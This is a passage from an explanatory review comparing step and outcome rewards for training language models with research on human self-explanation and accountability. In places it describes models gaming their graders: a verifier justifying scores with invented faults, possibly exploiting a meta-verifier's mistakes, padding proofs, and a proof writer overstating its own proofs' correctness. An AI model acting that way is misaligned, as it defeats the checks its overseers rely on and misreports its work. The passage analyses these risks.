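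**The proof score.** The team collected 17,503 problems from mathematics contests, generated proofs with an earlier model and had experts score a sample of them. A complete and rigorous proof scored 1. A proof with sound overall logic but minor errors or missing details scored 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed one scored 0. The judging model, or verifier, learned to write an analysis of any faults and then give a score. If the expert's score is $s$ and the verifier's is $s'$, its reward for the score is

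$$R_{\text{score}} = 1 - |s' - s|.$$

**Catching invented faults.** Like an outcome reward for solving problems, this reward can be earned with wrong reasoning. A verifier could correctly give a bad proof 0, justify the score with faults that don't exist, and still receive full reward. The team therefore had experts grade the verifier's analyses and trained a second checker, the meta-verifier, to predict those grades. It judges whether the reported faults are real and whether they justify the score. The verifier's reward then became the product of $R_{\text{score}}$ and the meta-verifier's grade, so a correct score earned nothing if the meta-verifier graded the analysis 0.

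In this small process-reward experiment, the average quality of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the accuracy of its scores stayed the same. But the meta-verifier that measured quality also supplied the reward, so these figures may overstate the improvement if the verifier learned to exploit the meta-verifier's mistakes.

**Rewarding honest self-assessment.** The proof writer at first tended to call its own proofs correct even when the verifier easily found flaws in them. The team made it write an assessment after each proof and rewarded both parts:

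$$R = 0.76\,R_{\text{proof}} + 0.24\,R_{\text{score}}\,R_{\text{meta}}.$$

Here $R_{\text{proof}}$ is the verifier's score for the proof, $R_{\text{score}}$ measures how closely the writer's own score matches the verifier's, and $R_{\text{meta}}$ measures the quality of the written assessment. The table lists the highest possible reward in several cases.

| Verifier's score for the proof | Writer's own score | Highest reward |
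|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

Admitting a failure always gets a higher reward than hiding it, but a good proof gets a much higher reward than an honest account of a bad one. The writer therefore gets the highest reward by finding and fixing its own mistakes before it finishes.

As the writer improved, its errors became harder for the verifier to catch, so the team repeatedly retrained the verifier on new proofs. To label each proof, the team generated many independent analyses and had the meta-verifier check every reported fault several times. If the meta-verifier confirmed enough of the analyses that gave the lowest score, the proof received that score. If it confirmed no faults, the proof received a score of 1. The team discarded unclear cases or sent them to experts.

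In the last two rounds, these automatic labels replaced human labels entirely. Shao and colleagues say that the labels agreed well with expert judgments but give no figure. The loop addresses the main danger of a fixed PRM. DeepSeek had earlier cited the resources needed for such retraining as a reason to avoid PRMs, but here it had little choice because there was no answer key to use instead.

**Contest results.** The final model reached gold-medal level at two olympiads. It fully solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, and at the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad it solved four of six and earned partial credit on another. On the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, it scored 118 out of 120, while the best human score was 90. Human experts graded these proofs.

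These scores depended on a great deal of computation for each problem, as well as on the model's training. The model started with 64 proofs and wrote 64 analyses of each, or 4,096 in total. It then revised the best proofs to address the faults found, stopping when one proof passed all 64 analyses or after 16 rounds.

DeepSeekMath-V2 grades whole proofs, so the training reward doesn't credit individual steps or depend on where the first error occurs. This avoids the padding problem that comes from adding up step scores, but a low score doesn't identify which part of the proof caused it. The model reached a high level with a learned judge of reasoning supplying the reward, but the study has no matched run trained only on final answers, so it can't show how much of that ability came from judging the reasoning.

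### When a sound proof is the outcome

Formal proof removes the need for a learned judge. The model writes its proof in the formal language of a proof assistant such as Lean or Isabelle, which checks that each step follows from the rules and the earlier steps. A proof that passes is guaranteed to be correct. Lean would reject a proof that reduced 16/64 to 1/4 by striking out the 6s, because no rule of arithmetic allows that step, but it would accept one that divided the numerator and denominator by 16.

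The distinction between outcome and process rewards then mostly disappears. A reward of 1 for a passing proof depends only on the final result, but it is also a reward for having no unsound steps, because trace error among accepted proofs is zero. In Wen and colleagues' theorem, this means flawed reasoning has no chance of success, so whenever some attempts succeed and others fail, the update favors the sound ones.

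Formal systems have also done well in contests. Shao and colleagues note that AlphaProof, from Google DeepMind, used intensive computation to reach silver-medal level at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. A year later, Seed-Prover solved five of the six problems, as many as DeepSeekMath-V2 solved with proofs in ordinary language. A system can therefore perform well even when every step must pass a formal check, but these systems differed too much to measure any performance lost to that requirement.

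Even with a perfect checker, rewarding only proofs that pass gives a proof with one invalid line in a hundred no more credit than a meaningless one. A proof assistant can report where checking failed, which identifies the first error exactly and with almost no extra work. But rewarding each valid line would again encourage the model to pad its proofs with valid but unnecessary lines.

The guarantee also covers only what the model writes in the formal language. If someone translates a question into that language incorrectly, the model may give a valid proof of the wrong statement. Models often work out an approach in ordinary language before writing the formal proof. The proof assistant doesn't check this informal work, so a model could write pages of confused reasoning before a valid proof and still earn the full reward.

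## Self-explanation in human learning and its limits

Psychologists have long studied a similar question in people: whether students learn more when they explain the steps of a solution or the sentences of a text to themselves. On average they do, though explaining made learning worse in some experiments.

Self-explanation means explaining new information to oneself to make sense of it. The explanation must contain an inference that goes beyond the material. Suppose a biology text says that a wall called the septum divides the heart down the middle. Working out that the wall keeps oxygen-rich blood apart from oxygen-poor blood is self-explanation, but paraphrasing the sentence is not. A teacher's explanation doesn't count, and neither does teaching the material to a classmate.

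Most experiments on self-explanation prompt some learners with a question such as "Why is this the right answer?" and compare them with learners who get no prompt. Many people explain things to themselves without being told to, so some of the unprompted learners probably do too. These experiments therefore measure the effect of prompting, which may be smaller than the effect of explaining.

### From a correlation to an experiment

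*Eliciting Self-Explanations Improves Understanding* (Chi, de Leeuw and colleagues, 1994) describes the 1989 study that started this line of research. Michelene Chi's team asked eight college students to say what they understood as they read three worked examples in an introductory physics text. Such examples often list steps without giving reasons. One line might tell students to treat a knot as the body on which the forces act, leaving them to work out why that choice helps.

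The four students who later did best on the end-of-chapter problems averaged 82% and had produced 15.3 self-explanations per example. The other four averaged 46% and had produced 2.8. Other researchers found the same correlation among people learning to program, apply the principles of electricity and magnetism, and solve algebra word problems. But a correlation can't show that explaining caused the success, because more able students may both explain more and score higher.

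The 1994 experiment therefore prompted students to explain instead of waiting for them to do it on their own. Twenty-four eighth-graders read a 101-sentence passage on the circulatory system from a popular high-school textbook. Fourteen explained what each sentence meant after reading it, and the other ten read the passage twice.

All the students answered questions before and after reading. The easiest questions covered facts that the passage stated directly. Harder ones required students to combine several sentences or infer what the passage left out. For example, the passage gave the function of only 11 of the system's 22 components, and it described the valves in the veins without explaining why the pulmonary vein has none. In the final set, students had to apply what they had learned to questions about health.

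The prompted group improved more than the control group. Within the prompted group, the students who explained most did better on very complex questions than those who explained least. They also all finished with a correct overall picture of how blood circulates, which many of the other students lacked.

The comparison between high and low explainers has the same weakness as the 1989 study, because ability may account for both the explaining and the scores. Comparing the prompted and unprompted students avoids that problem, but the groups were small and the prompted students studied for longer. They took 2 hours and 5 minutes on average, while the unprompted students took 1 hour and 6 minutes, although Chi and colleagues intended the second reading to make the times roughly equal.

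### The average effect

Later experiments have usually found a benefit too. A meta-analysis by Bisra and colleagues (2018) pooled 69 comparisons from 64 research reports and found an average effect of $g = 0.55$. The statistic $g$ is the difference between the two groups' average scores, divided by the standard deviation of the scores:

$$g = \frac{\text{mean}_{\text{prompted}} - \text{mean}_{\text{unprompted}}}{\text{standard deviation}}.$$

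If scores follow a bell curve, a value of 0.55 means that the average prompted learner outscored about 71% of the unprompted ones.

The size of the effect varied with study design. Clearing House Unterricht's *Self-explanation as a learning strategy* (2023), a short review for teachers, lists the results for each feature the meta-analysis examined. The table gives four of these features.

| Feature of the study | Category | Effect ($g$) | Comparisons |
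|---|---|---|---|
| What the other group received | No additional explanation | 0.67 | 41 |
| | Explanations from an instructor | 0.35 | 6 |
| | Another strategy or technique | 0.30 | 7 |
| What the prompt asked for | Conceptualizing | 0.87 | 13 |
| | Explaining | 0.68 | 12 |
| | Justifying | 0.42 | 20 |
| | Reflecting on one's own thinking | 0.19 | 3 |
| Region | North America | 0.53 | 42 |
| | Europe | 0.48 | 18 |
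| | East Asia | 1.91 | 6 |
| Study time | Longer for explainers | 0.72 | 16 |
| | Equal | 0.41 | 5 |
| | Not reported | 0.51 | 47 |

The first three features made a statistically significant difference. The effect of self-explanation was about half as large when the comparison group received an instructor's explanations or used another technique. The six East Asian comparisons raise the overall average, and it is unclear why their effects were so large.

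The effect did not differ significantly with study time, but this is weak evidence that study time doesn't matter, because only five comparisons had equal study times and 47 did not report whether the times were equal. The effect also did not differ significantly across subject areas, at 0.57 in science and 0.44 in mathematics. It was similar on tests of recall (0.50) and tests of transfer to new problems (0.53). These comparisons are all between different experiments, so a difference between two categories may have some other cause.

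Pooled results for mathematics alone show small to moderate gains in carrying out procedures, understanding concepts, and adapting procedures to new problems on tests given right after the session. There is much less evidence that these gains last or that self-explanation prompts work reliably in ordinary classrooms. The gains were larger when learners had help producing good explanations, such as training beforehand or a structured response format.

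### Two ways explaining might help

One proposed mechanism is integration, in which learners connect pieces of new information with each other and with what they already know. This also gives them a chance to notice conflicts. For example, a student who believes that blood simply flows from the heart to the body and back may read that the heart also sends blood to the lungs without noticing the conflict. Trying to explain why blood goes to the lungs is more likely to expose the mistake.

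The other mechanism is attention to structure. In the equation 3 + 4 + 8 = __ + 8, many children read the equals sign as an instruction to add up the numbers before it, so they write 15. Explaining why the answer is 7 draws attention to the position of the equals sign and to the number after it, which matter in every problem of this type, whatever the particular numbers are.

Rittle-Johnson (2006) found that self-explanation helped children learn and remember a correct procedure for such problems and apply it to new ones, whether or not they had received direct instruction. Self-explanation did not produce greater gains on a separate measure of conceptual knowledge. These results fit the second mechanism better than the idea that explaining deepens understanding in general.

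Williams and Lombrozo, in *The Role of Explanation in Discovery and Generalization* (2010), made the second mechanism more specific by arguing that explaining leads people to interpret what they are learning in terms of unifying patterns. The idea comes from philosophical theories in which a good explanation shows that a fact is one case of something general. On this account, a person who asks why a vehicle belongs to some category will look for a rule that covers the other vehicles too.

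A simpler possibility than a search for patterns is that explaining just makes people pay more attention or try harder. Under either account, explaining should help when the material has a reliable pattern. If the pattern has exceptions, more attention should still help, but searching for patterns could hurt learning.

### Rules with exceptions

Williams, Lombrozo and Rehder (2013), in *The Hazards of Explanation*, tested this prediction with 240 people from the University of California, Berkeley. The participants learned to sort ten imaginary vehicles into two categories, Dax and Kez. Each description listed five features. One was a color that no other vehicle had, one suggested a hot or a cold climate, and three were irrelevant.

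Participants could succeed by memorizing the ten colors or by noticing that a Dax was built for the cold and a Kez for the heat. The climate pattern held for all ten vehicles for half of the participants, but failed for two vehicles in every round for the other half.

After each guess, participants learned the right category and had seven seconds to study the vehicle. Half explained aloud why it might belong to that category, while the rest said aloud whatever they were thinking. Both groups studied the same vehicles for the same time in each round. The session ended when a participant sorted all ten vehicles correctly, or after 15 rounds.

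The detailed results are in an earlier account of the same experiment, Williams, Lombrozo and Rehder's *Why does explaining help learning?* (2010). The last two columns show how accurately participants later sorted single features.

| Climate pattern | Task | Learned all ten | Average rounds | Climate features | Colors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable | Explain | 93% | 6.9 | 83% | 78% |
| | Think aloud | 88% | 7.9 | 74% | 83% |
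| Misleading | Explain | 48% | 11.5 | 70% | 81% |
| | Think aloud | 75% | 10.2 | 60% | 89% |

With the misleading pattern, more than half of the explainers never learned to sort the vehicles, compared with a quarter of those who thought aloud. The explainers were slightly faster with the reliable pattern, but the difference could be due to chance. In both cases, they learned more about climate and less about color. Greater attention or effort alone can't easily explain this result, because it should have helped with the colors as well.

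A second experiment, with 164 participants, used descriptions of people instead of vehicles. Participants learned which of ten people often gave to charity and which rarely did. Each person had a unique name and picture, and two patterns, based on age and personality, also predicted giving. Half the participants explained each person's behavior while studying. The others expected to explain it later, so both groups had reason to think an explanation existed.

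Explaining made no significant difference when the patterns were reliable. When each pattern had two exceptions, the explainers made more errors ($d = 0.54$, a measure much like $g$). The increase was clearest for the people who broke the patterns, and it persisted into the last of five rounds, after repeated corrections.

Williams and colleagues designed these artificial tasks to expose the problem. They point out that overlooking an exception can even be useful when observations are noisy and the underlying pattern is real. This may be one reason self-explanation works well in mathematics and science, where many rules have few exceptions.

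The rules for English articles, for example, are hard for learners to apply. Learners have to choose between "a", "an", "the" and no article in sentences such as "Yesterday, I bought a TV. Today, __ TV broke." The answer here is "the" because the noun has already been mentioned. Native speakers apply such rules without trouble but can rarely state them.

*Is Self-Explanation Always Better?* (Wylie, Koedinger and Mitamura, 2009) tested three versions of a computer tutor with 61 adults in English classes. In one version, students chose the article and then typed an explanation, without feedback on the explanation. In another, they picked the explanation from a menu and learned whether it was right. In the third, they only chose articles, but completed 84 sentences instead of 28 to make the study time similar.

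| Tutor | Sentences | Average minutes | Articles correct before | Articles correct after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typed explanation | 28 | 18.5 | 58.9% | 73.5% |
| Explanation from a menu | 28 | 13.3 | 69.7% | 76.6% |
| Practice only | 84 | 15.2 | 60.4% | 74.4% |

Neither kind of explanation led to better article choices than practice. The menu group improved least, though it started with the highest score. Students did not get significantly better at picking the rule behind an answer, even after practicing this with feedback.

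Wylie and colleagues suggest that explaining may have narrowed students' attention to a few features of the sentence. They compare this with verbal overshadowing, in which describing a face makes people worse at recognizing it. They also found that students with low initial scores tended to learn more efficiently when they typed explanations, while those with high initial scores tended to learn more efficiently when they only practiced. Practice may be inefficient for beginners who still get most items wrong.

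*Extending the self-explanation effect to second language grammar* later compared choosing the grammatical article with choosing the explanation for a highlighted article, among 101 students. Wylie, Sheng and colleagues (2011), in *Effects of adaptive prompted self-explanation on robust learning of second language grammar*, compared practice against a tutor that adapted its self-explanation prompts, among 92 students. In these experiments, learners who explained became better at stating the general rule but no better at applying it.

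### Explaining right answers and wrong ones

The benefit also depends on whether what is being explained is true. Kuhn and Katz (2009) asked schoolchildren to predict outcomes in a scientific problem where several variables might matter. Some children explained why they thought each variable would or would not make a difference, while others only made predictions. Many of the predictions were wrong.

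The children who had explained were later worse at drawing conclusions from evidence. They more often defended a causal claim by describing how the cause might work, and ignored data on whether the supposed cause and effect occurred together. Explaining seems to have made them more attached to the theories they already held.

Robert Siegler (1995) compared having children explain correct answers with having them explain their own. He gave five-year-olds problems about number conservation, the principle that spreading out a row of objects does not change how many there are. One group tried each problem and then explained the correct answer. A second group explained its own answer before learning whether it was right. A third group learned whether its answers were right but explained nothing.

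The children who explained correct answers solved substantially more transfer problems than those who explained their own answers, who did no better than the third group. Since the children's own answers were often wrong, many of those explanations justified a mistake.

Explaining one's own work can help if the work is usually right. In an experiment by Robert Gagné and Ernest Smith (1962), high-school boys gave a reason for each move while solving fairly easy problems. They usually solved them correctly and did better on later, harder problems than boys who had given no reasons.

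Explaining wrong answers can also help if learners know they are wrong. Siegler and Zhe Chen (2008) had children predict what would happen in a water-displacement task and then observe the result. Children who explained both the correct outcome and why a common prediction was wrong did better on new problems than those who explained only the correct outcome. In two other experiments, however, explaining both right and wrong answers was more helpful only for learners with enough prior knowledge.

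Worked examples are one way to give learners correct reasoning to explain. In *Worked examples, cognitive aptitudes and the self-explanation mechanism* (2026), Bichler, Stadler and colleagues asked whether such examples help because they lead to better explanations. They analyzed data from 115 university students who were randomly assigned to see worked examples (57) or not (58). Each student had 45 minutes for six statistics problems. A typical problem described a researcher's question, along with relevant and irrelevant details, and students had to say how to answer the question statistically.

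Every student wrote and justified a solution. Graders gave up to three points for each of 18 claims, for a maximum of 54. A complete claim earned three points if the student applied it fully to the case and one if the student did not connect it to the case. The worked-example group averaged 15.9 points and the other group 13.6.

The team then estimated how much of the learning benefit passed through explanation quality. In its simplest form, the calculation is

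$$\text{indirect effect} = a \times b,$$

where $a$ is the increase in explanation quality from worked examples and $b$ is the increase in learning for each point of explanation quality. For students with average prior knowledge, the indirect effect was 0.43 points on a 26-point test, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.09 to 0.91. It was 0.63 points for students with little prior knowledge. For those with more, the estimate was 0.25, which could be due to chance. Among students with little prior knowledge, a larger benefit of 1.42 points did not pass through explanation quality at all.

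The original study, with 74 students and three problems, found no indirect effect. Bichler and colleagues trust the new result more because they had a larger sample and measured explanation quality on twice as many problems, but they say the sample was still too small for the statistical power they wanted. The team assigned the worked examples at random but not the quality of the explanations, so students who explained well may have learned more for other reasons. And since every student wrote explanations, the experiment cannot show how much they would have learned without them.

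### What the prompt asks for

A prompt directs learners' effort toward one part of the material and may lead them to neglect another. Kirsten Berthold and colleagues (2011) gave college students an online lesson on tax law. One group answered "why" questions that linked the steps to the underlying principles, while the other took notes. The group that answered questions wrote more about the principles and understood the concepts better, but they also did fewer calculations during the lesson and learned the procedures less well.

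Berthold and Renkl (2009) found a similar trade-off among high-school students who studied worked examples in probability. Prompts such as "Why do you calculate the total possible outcome by multiplying?" improved students' comprehension of the principles but reduced their success on transfer problems.

Prompts about procedures can instead reduce understanding. Große and Renkl (2006) found that learners prompted to compare two solution methods understood less than learners who studied the same examples without a prompt.

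Timothy Nokes and colleagues (2011) compared two kinds of prompt, using worked examples in high-school physics. One kind asked students to fill in the reasoning missing from a step, for example by restating the step in their own words. The other asked what new information each step gave them, to make them revise what they already believed. Students given the first kind applied the procedures better to new problems. The researchers thought this kind suited the material because the reasoning behind the steps was not obvious and few students had misconceptions to correct. The experiment did not test conceptual knowledge, so it may have missed benefits of the second kind.

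Self-explanation can promote transfer when learners explain a pattern or method that the new problems require. But when the test depends on fluent calculation, time spent on principles may leave too little time for practice.

### Explaining instead of practicing

Learners often need about twice as long per problem when they explain, so a fair comparison gives the other group something useful to do with the same time, such as solving more problems. Matthews and Rittle-Johnson (2009) used equations such as 7 + 3 + 9 = 7 + __ and found no benefit from self-explanation over solving twice as many problems. But the children had also been taught the underlying concept, so explaining may have had less to add.

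In *Is self-explanation worth the time?*, McEldoon, Durkin and Rittle-Johnson (2013) repeated the comparison without that instruction, working with 69 children in grades 2 to 4 who had trouble with such equations. All the children first learned, on two problems, to add the three numbers on one side and then subtract the number on the other. They then solved more problems and learned the correct answer to each.

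A control group of 17 children solved six problems, which took 6.3 minutes on average. Another 21 children solved the same six and, for each, explained how an imaginary pupil had reached the right answer and why it was right, and how one had reached a wrong answer and why it was wrong. This took 14.3 minutes. The remaining 31 children solved twelve problems without explaining any answers, which took 12.0 minutes.

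The children took one test immediately afterward and another about two weeks later, and the table combines both. The $p$-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the two conditions were equally effective.

| Skill | Explaining compared with six problems | Explaining compared with twelve problems |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing what the equals sign means | No clear difference | No clear difference |
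| Recognizing valid forms of equation | Better ($p = 0.002$) | Slightly better ($p = 0.06$) |
| Solving problems like the practiced ones | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Adapting the procedure to new problems | Slightly better ($p = 0.05$) | Slightly better ($p = 0.07$) |

The advantage of explaining shrank when the other children had more practice, but it did not clearly disappear. The experiment was too small to show whether it did. If the true differences from the twelve-problem group were as large as those observed in the two "slightly better" rows, they would be statistically significant in a study of this size less than half the time.

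The children's explanations were also shallow. They could describe a correct procedure about 75% of the time, but when asked why an answer was right or wrong, only 6% of their explanations mentioned that the two sides had to be equal. More help with explaining might have produced a larger benefit. Vincent Aleven and Kenneth Koedinger (2002) gave high-school geometry students a glossary of principles and feedback on their explanations. These students gained more conceptual knowledge and did better on transfer problems than students who spent the time on extra practice.

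Giving students feedback on explanations in their own words used to require a teacher or hundreds of handwritten rules. Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Practice Less, Explain More*, used a language model to give this feedback. They recruited 92 adults online to practice calculus for exactly 60 minutes. After each problem, one group wrote an explanation and revised it in response to the model's comments. After two failed attempts, the model showed them a good explanation. A second group picked an explanation from a menu, and a control group went straight to the next problem.

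| Group | People | Problems completed | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 29 | 58.9 | 75.2% | 84.6% |
| Explanation from a menu | 35 | 43.8 | 75.4% | 81.3% |
| Written explanation with feedback | 28 | 16.9 | 76.0% | 85.2% |

People who wrote explanations spent about three and a half minutes on each problem, while the control group spent one. Both groups improved by about nine percentage points, so explaining did not raise the final score, but the people who explained worked through less than a third as many problems.

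In the main test of transfer, participants had to decide whether a function had a well-defined slope at a certain point and explain their choice. The problems left out information needed to decide, so the correct answer was "Not enough information". Participants who had practiced writing explanations scored 11.9 percentage points higher than the control group on the quality of these explanations. They also chose the correct answer 9.3 percentage points more often, but that difference could easily be due to chance ($p = 0.18$).

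The result for explanation quality is fairly weak. The paper gives a $p$-value of 0.03, but its reported test statistic implies about 0.04. Both are below the usual threshold of 0.05. A language model graded the explanations, and the group that did best had just spent an hour writing explanations for a language model that used the same scoring scale, so some of its advantage may reflect practice at satisfying this kind of grader. The group also received far more feedback than the others, so Chen and colleagues caution against attributing the result to self-explanation alone and propose adding a group that gets feedback without explaining.

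Instructors can also provide an explanation instead of prompting students to produce one, which usually takes less time. A meta-analysis of six experiments with worked examples found no overall difference between the two approaches. Self-explanation had an advantage only in experiments where learners could produce reasonable explanations. Peter Gerjets and colleagues (2006) found that college students who already had an instructor's explanations did worse on transfer problems when they also had to explain the examples themselves.

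Repeated testing may be more effective than self-explanation for remembering material over a long period. Douglas Larsen and colleagues (2013) compared the two techniques in medical students, whom they tested six months later. Both techniques worked better than ordinary study, but repeated testing had a much larger effect. Students who combined the two remembered slightly more than those who only took the tests, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

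## How far human findings carry over to step rewards

In both the human and machine results, explaining seems to help most where rules are reliable, but it can entrench mistakes and takes time from other work. Similar results can have different causes, though, and a human finding helps predict the effect of a step reward only if its cause is also present in training.

### Prompting an explanation and grading one

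Self-explanation studies differ from step-reward training mainly in that they prompt learners to explain but seldom reward the explanation. Learners benefit because they work out something the material left unsaid, and they could benefit just as much if nobody read what they wrote. A model writes its steps with or without a step reward, and the reward changes which steps it tends to write in future.

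Chain-of-thought prompting is therefore the closest machine counterpart of a self-explanation prompt, and it improved the largest models' answers without any grading. In some human experiments, such as those with geometry and calculus students, learners did receive feedback on their explanations, but it included what to improve, whereas a step reward is only a number.

A model's written steps may also contribute less than a person's explanation. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) measures how much steps change a model's chance of success. With thinking mode off, 24% of responses from Qwen3 models had a high chance of success from the first step. Turning it on raised that share to 61% but did not produce more responses that recovered partway through. When the chance of success is already high, later steps can add little, however sound they are.

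The paper also tested a small Qwen3 model on 100 examples whose prompts included a cue pointing to an answer. Most of the steps the model wrote made no real difference to its answer. A psychologist would not count such text as self-explanation unless it contained a new inference, but a soundness checker could still give it the highest score.

### People judged on how they decide

A closer human parallel comes from research on accountability. This research distinguishes process accountability, where people expect to justify how they reached a judgment, from outcome accountability, where they expect to be evaluated only on its accuracy.

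*The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (De Langhe, van Osselaer and Wierenga, 2011) compared the two kinds of accountability. In the first experiment, 131 students each made 120 predictions of the popularity of phones designed for elderly people, which differed in color, shape and number of buttons. They saw the correct score after each prediction. One group expected an interview about its strategy, and the other expected a score for accuracy.

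For some students, the effects of the features added up. If $C_1$, $C_2$ and $C_3$ are each 1 when a phone has the more popular version of a feature and 0 otherwise, its popularity was

$$P_{\text{add}} = 1 + 3C_1 + 2C_2 + C_3,$$

plus some random noise. For the others, the features interacted:

$$P_{\text{int}} = 7 - \tfrac{2}{3}(P_{\text{add}} - 4)^2.$$

| Features equal to 1 | Popularity when features add up | Popularity when features interact |
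|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| $C_1$ | 4 | 7 |
| $C_1$ and $C_2$ | 6 | 4.3 |
| All three | 7 | 1 |

Students who expected to justify their strategy made smaller errors when the features added up, but the type of accountability made no significant difference when the features interacted. Two further experiments confirmed the advantage in the additive task, with average errors of 2.46 against 2.73 in one and 1.38 against 1.71 in the other.

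De Langhe and colleagues explain this by suggesting that people can predict in two ways: by weighting each feature and adding up the results, or by recalling similar phones. Weighting works only when the features' effects add up, while recall works in both tasks. In the third experiment, the team fitted a formula for each strategy to each student's predictions. Among students who scored low on a questionnaire about analytical thinking, the weighting formula fitted better under process accountability than under outcome accountability. The fit of the recall formula did not depend on the type of accountability.

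These experiments had no group without accountability, so they can't show whether process accountability helped or outcome accountability hurt. In 2017, psychologists in Berlin and Basel reported two experiments that included such a group. In Berlin, 144 people estimated how toxic 25 imaginary bugs were from the length of their legs, antennae and wings and the number of spots on their backs. The features combined by multiplication. Everyone made 250 estimates with feedback and earned money for accuracy. In 20 randomly chosen trials, one group also had to justify their estimates so that another person could reproduce them. A second group stated how much each feature contributed, and a third did neither.

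Justifying changed neither accuracy nor strategy. On a final test with new bugs, the data were between five and six times as probable under the assumption that the three conditions had the same effect as under the assumption that they differed. Justifying also didn't help in the Basel experiment, which had 110 participants and used features whose effects added up, a setting where process accountability should have helped. Participants who gave better justifications were not more accurate. Participants became slightly less confident immediately after justifying an estimate.

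The Berlin and Basel design more closely matches common training practice, where developers add a process reward to an outcome reward. Everyone was paid for accuracy, and the justification group could also win a voucher. Their odds of winning improved the more closely a reader could reproduce their estimates. But people justified fewer than a tenth of their estimates, so a stronger demand for justification might have had an effect.

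If holding people accountable for outcomes does hurt their performance, the reason may not apply to models. *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (2017) describes researchers' worry that responsibility for results makes people too apprehensive to perform well. Nothing in the update rule for an outcome reward corresponds to apprehension.

Other evidence is mixed. In *Hour of Judgment*, Sluga closely replicated the additive phone task and found an advantage for process accountability about half as large as in the original, with much weaker statistical support. Van Rinsum (2020), in *How to improve project funding decisions*, reports better decisions when the focus was on process rather than outcomes. But Sluga also cites experiments by Philip Eskenazi in which people held accountable for their process did worse on word puzzles that require insight than people with no accountability.

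Patil, Vieider and Tetlock (2014), in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, identify a further limit of the laboratory studies. Most participants don't know what their evaluator regards as a good process, so they look for the most defensible strategy they can find, which encourages careful thought. Employees often do know the approved procedure and can follow it even when it works badly. (The review also says that outcome accountability improved performance when the phone features interacted, but de Langhe and colleagues found no difference.)

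Reinforcement learning is more like the workplace than the laboratory in this respect. De Langhe's students expected a single interview after all 120 predictions, whereas a model in training may receive many thousands of scores from the same PRM. The model therefore has far more opportunity to learn what the PRM overrates.

### Systems trained to explain

Some machine experiments come closer to self-explanation than step rewards do. *Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure* (2021), an early example, describes reinforcement learning agents that typically struggled with tasks that depended on relations between things or on cause and effect. Training the agents to also predict descriptions and explanations in words helped them learn both kinds of structure.

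This fits the idea that explanations direct a learner's attention to structure. But the agents learned to predict correct explanations of the task, which is more like studying an instructor's explanation than producing one's own. The method also differs from a step reward because the agents had a text to match, with no learned judge whose mistakes they could exploit.

*Thinker* (2025) trained a language model to use its own reasoning in a similar way. The model gives a quick answer, checks it, works through the problem more slowly if the answer seems wrong, and then summarizes the solution. Removing the summary stage lowered the average accuracy of its quick answers from 26.75% to 24.84%. The paper suggests that condensing the reasoning improves the model's later quick answers, much as self-explanation is supposed to help people on later problems. But the difference is under two points, and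 the slower stage often made up for it.

Fan and colleagues' experiment with models that judge solutions is stronger evidence that writing an explanation can help even when the explanation isn't graded. The reward depended only on the final verdict, yet most of the improvement in finding errors disappeared when the model didn't write an analysis first.

### Tasks on which thinking does harm

Tania Lombrozo, who co-wrote the vehicle-sorting study, set out a broader theory in a 2024 paper on learning by thinking. The theory treats explaining to oneself, comparing and reasoning as ways to learn without new observations. Such thinking can also do harm. In *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, Liu, Geng, Lombrozo and colleagues (2024) argue that many of the harmful cases arise because putting thoughts into words favors one way of representing a problem when the task needs another.

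Liu and colleagues tested whether chain-of-thought reasoning hurts language models on tasks where verbal thinking makes people perform worse. They adapted six such tasks and compared models that answered directly with models that reasoned first.

| Task | Likely reason that thinking hurts people | Effect of a chain of thought on models |
|---|---|---|
| Recognizing strings that follow a hidden grammar | The pattern is hard to put into words | Worse for seven of eight models; GPT-4o fell from 87.5% to 64.4% |
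| Recognizing a face | Words describe faces poorly | Worse for all six models; GPT-4o fell from 64.0% to 51.2% |
| Learning labels when a rule has exceptions | Explaining favors simple rules | Slower for all three models; GPT-4o took 12.5 rounds instead of 2.9 |
| Noticing that two statements conflict | People in the study had no training in logic | Mixed; on one dataset GPT-4o rose from 53.2% to 93.9% and Gemini 1.5 Pro fell from 73.2% to 68.2% |
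| Judging when tilted glasses will spill | Imagining the movement works better than words | No clear difference |
| Choosing an apartment with many features | Memory is limited | Mostly better; Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 81% to 95% on the easiest choices |

On the paper's grammar task, o1-preview, an OpenAI model that always reasons first, scored 36.3 points lower than GPT-4o answering directly. These are different models, so the gap can't be attributed to reasoning alone. GPT-4o's own drop of 23.1 points when it reasoned first is better evidence of reasoning's effect.

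The task with exceptions used imaginary vehicles, as the human experiment had. One feature predicted the category for eight vehicles out of ten, and a unique license plate identified each vehicle. When GPT-4o answered directly, it usually labelled all ten correctly by the second or third round. When it reasoned first, it still got only about eight right after 15 rounds, the score it would get by relying on the one predictive feature. Strong instructions to match license plates restored its performance to the level of direct answers.

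The models' failure was much larger than the human one. People who explained the misleading vehicles needed little more than one extra round on average. People also had to remember the labels, while the models had every earlier vehicle and its correct label in context, so a model that answered directly could look up the license plate. Both may prefer a simple rule, but memory limits can't explain the models' failure.

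Liu and colleagues also tested whether human failures predict losses from chains of thought better than chance. They compared their 50 results with random draws of 50 from 378 earlier comparisons of direct answers and chains of thought. None of 100,000 draws showed as large an average loss. This comparison somewhat overstates the certainty, because the 50 results came from only six tasks and results on the same task tend to be similar. The three tasks without consistent losses also show that human failure alone is not enough to predict a loss, and that one has to consider whether the models share the limitation behind it.

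### Longer reasoning in newer models

The models in *Mind Your Step* are now old, but studies from 2026 also find that more reasoning can lower accuracy. In *BrainBench* (2026), a test of common sense, extended thinking helped recent models work out what a speaker meant in a social situation. It lowered accuracy on some questions about everyday physics and on trick questions that depend on which part of a sentence a word applies to. The paper suggests that the models sometimes abandoned a correct first answer after more reasoning.

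*To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) tested models on questions about what other people believe or intend. The models failed more often when they reasoned longer, and limiting the length of their reasoning helped. They often looked at the answer options first, then found reasons for one of them. Making them reach a conclusion before matching it to an option reduced this problem.

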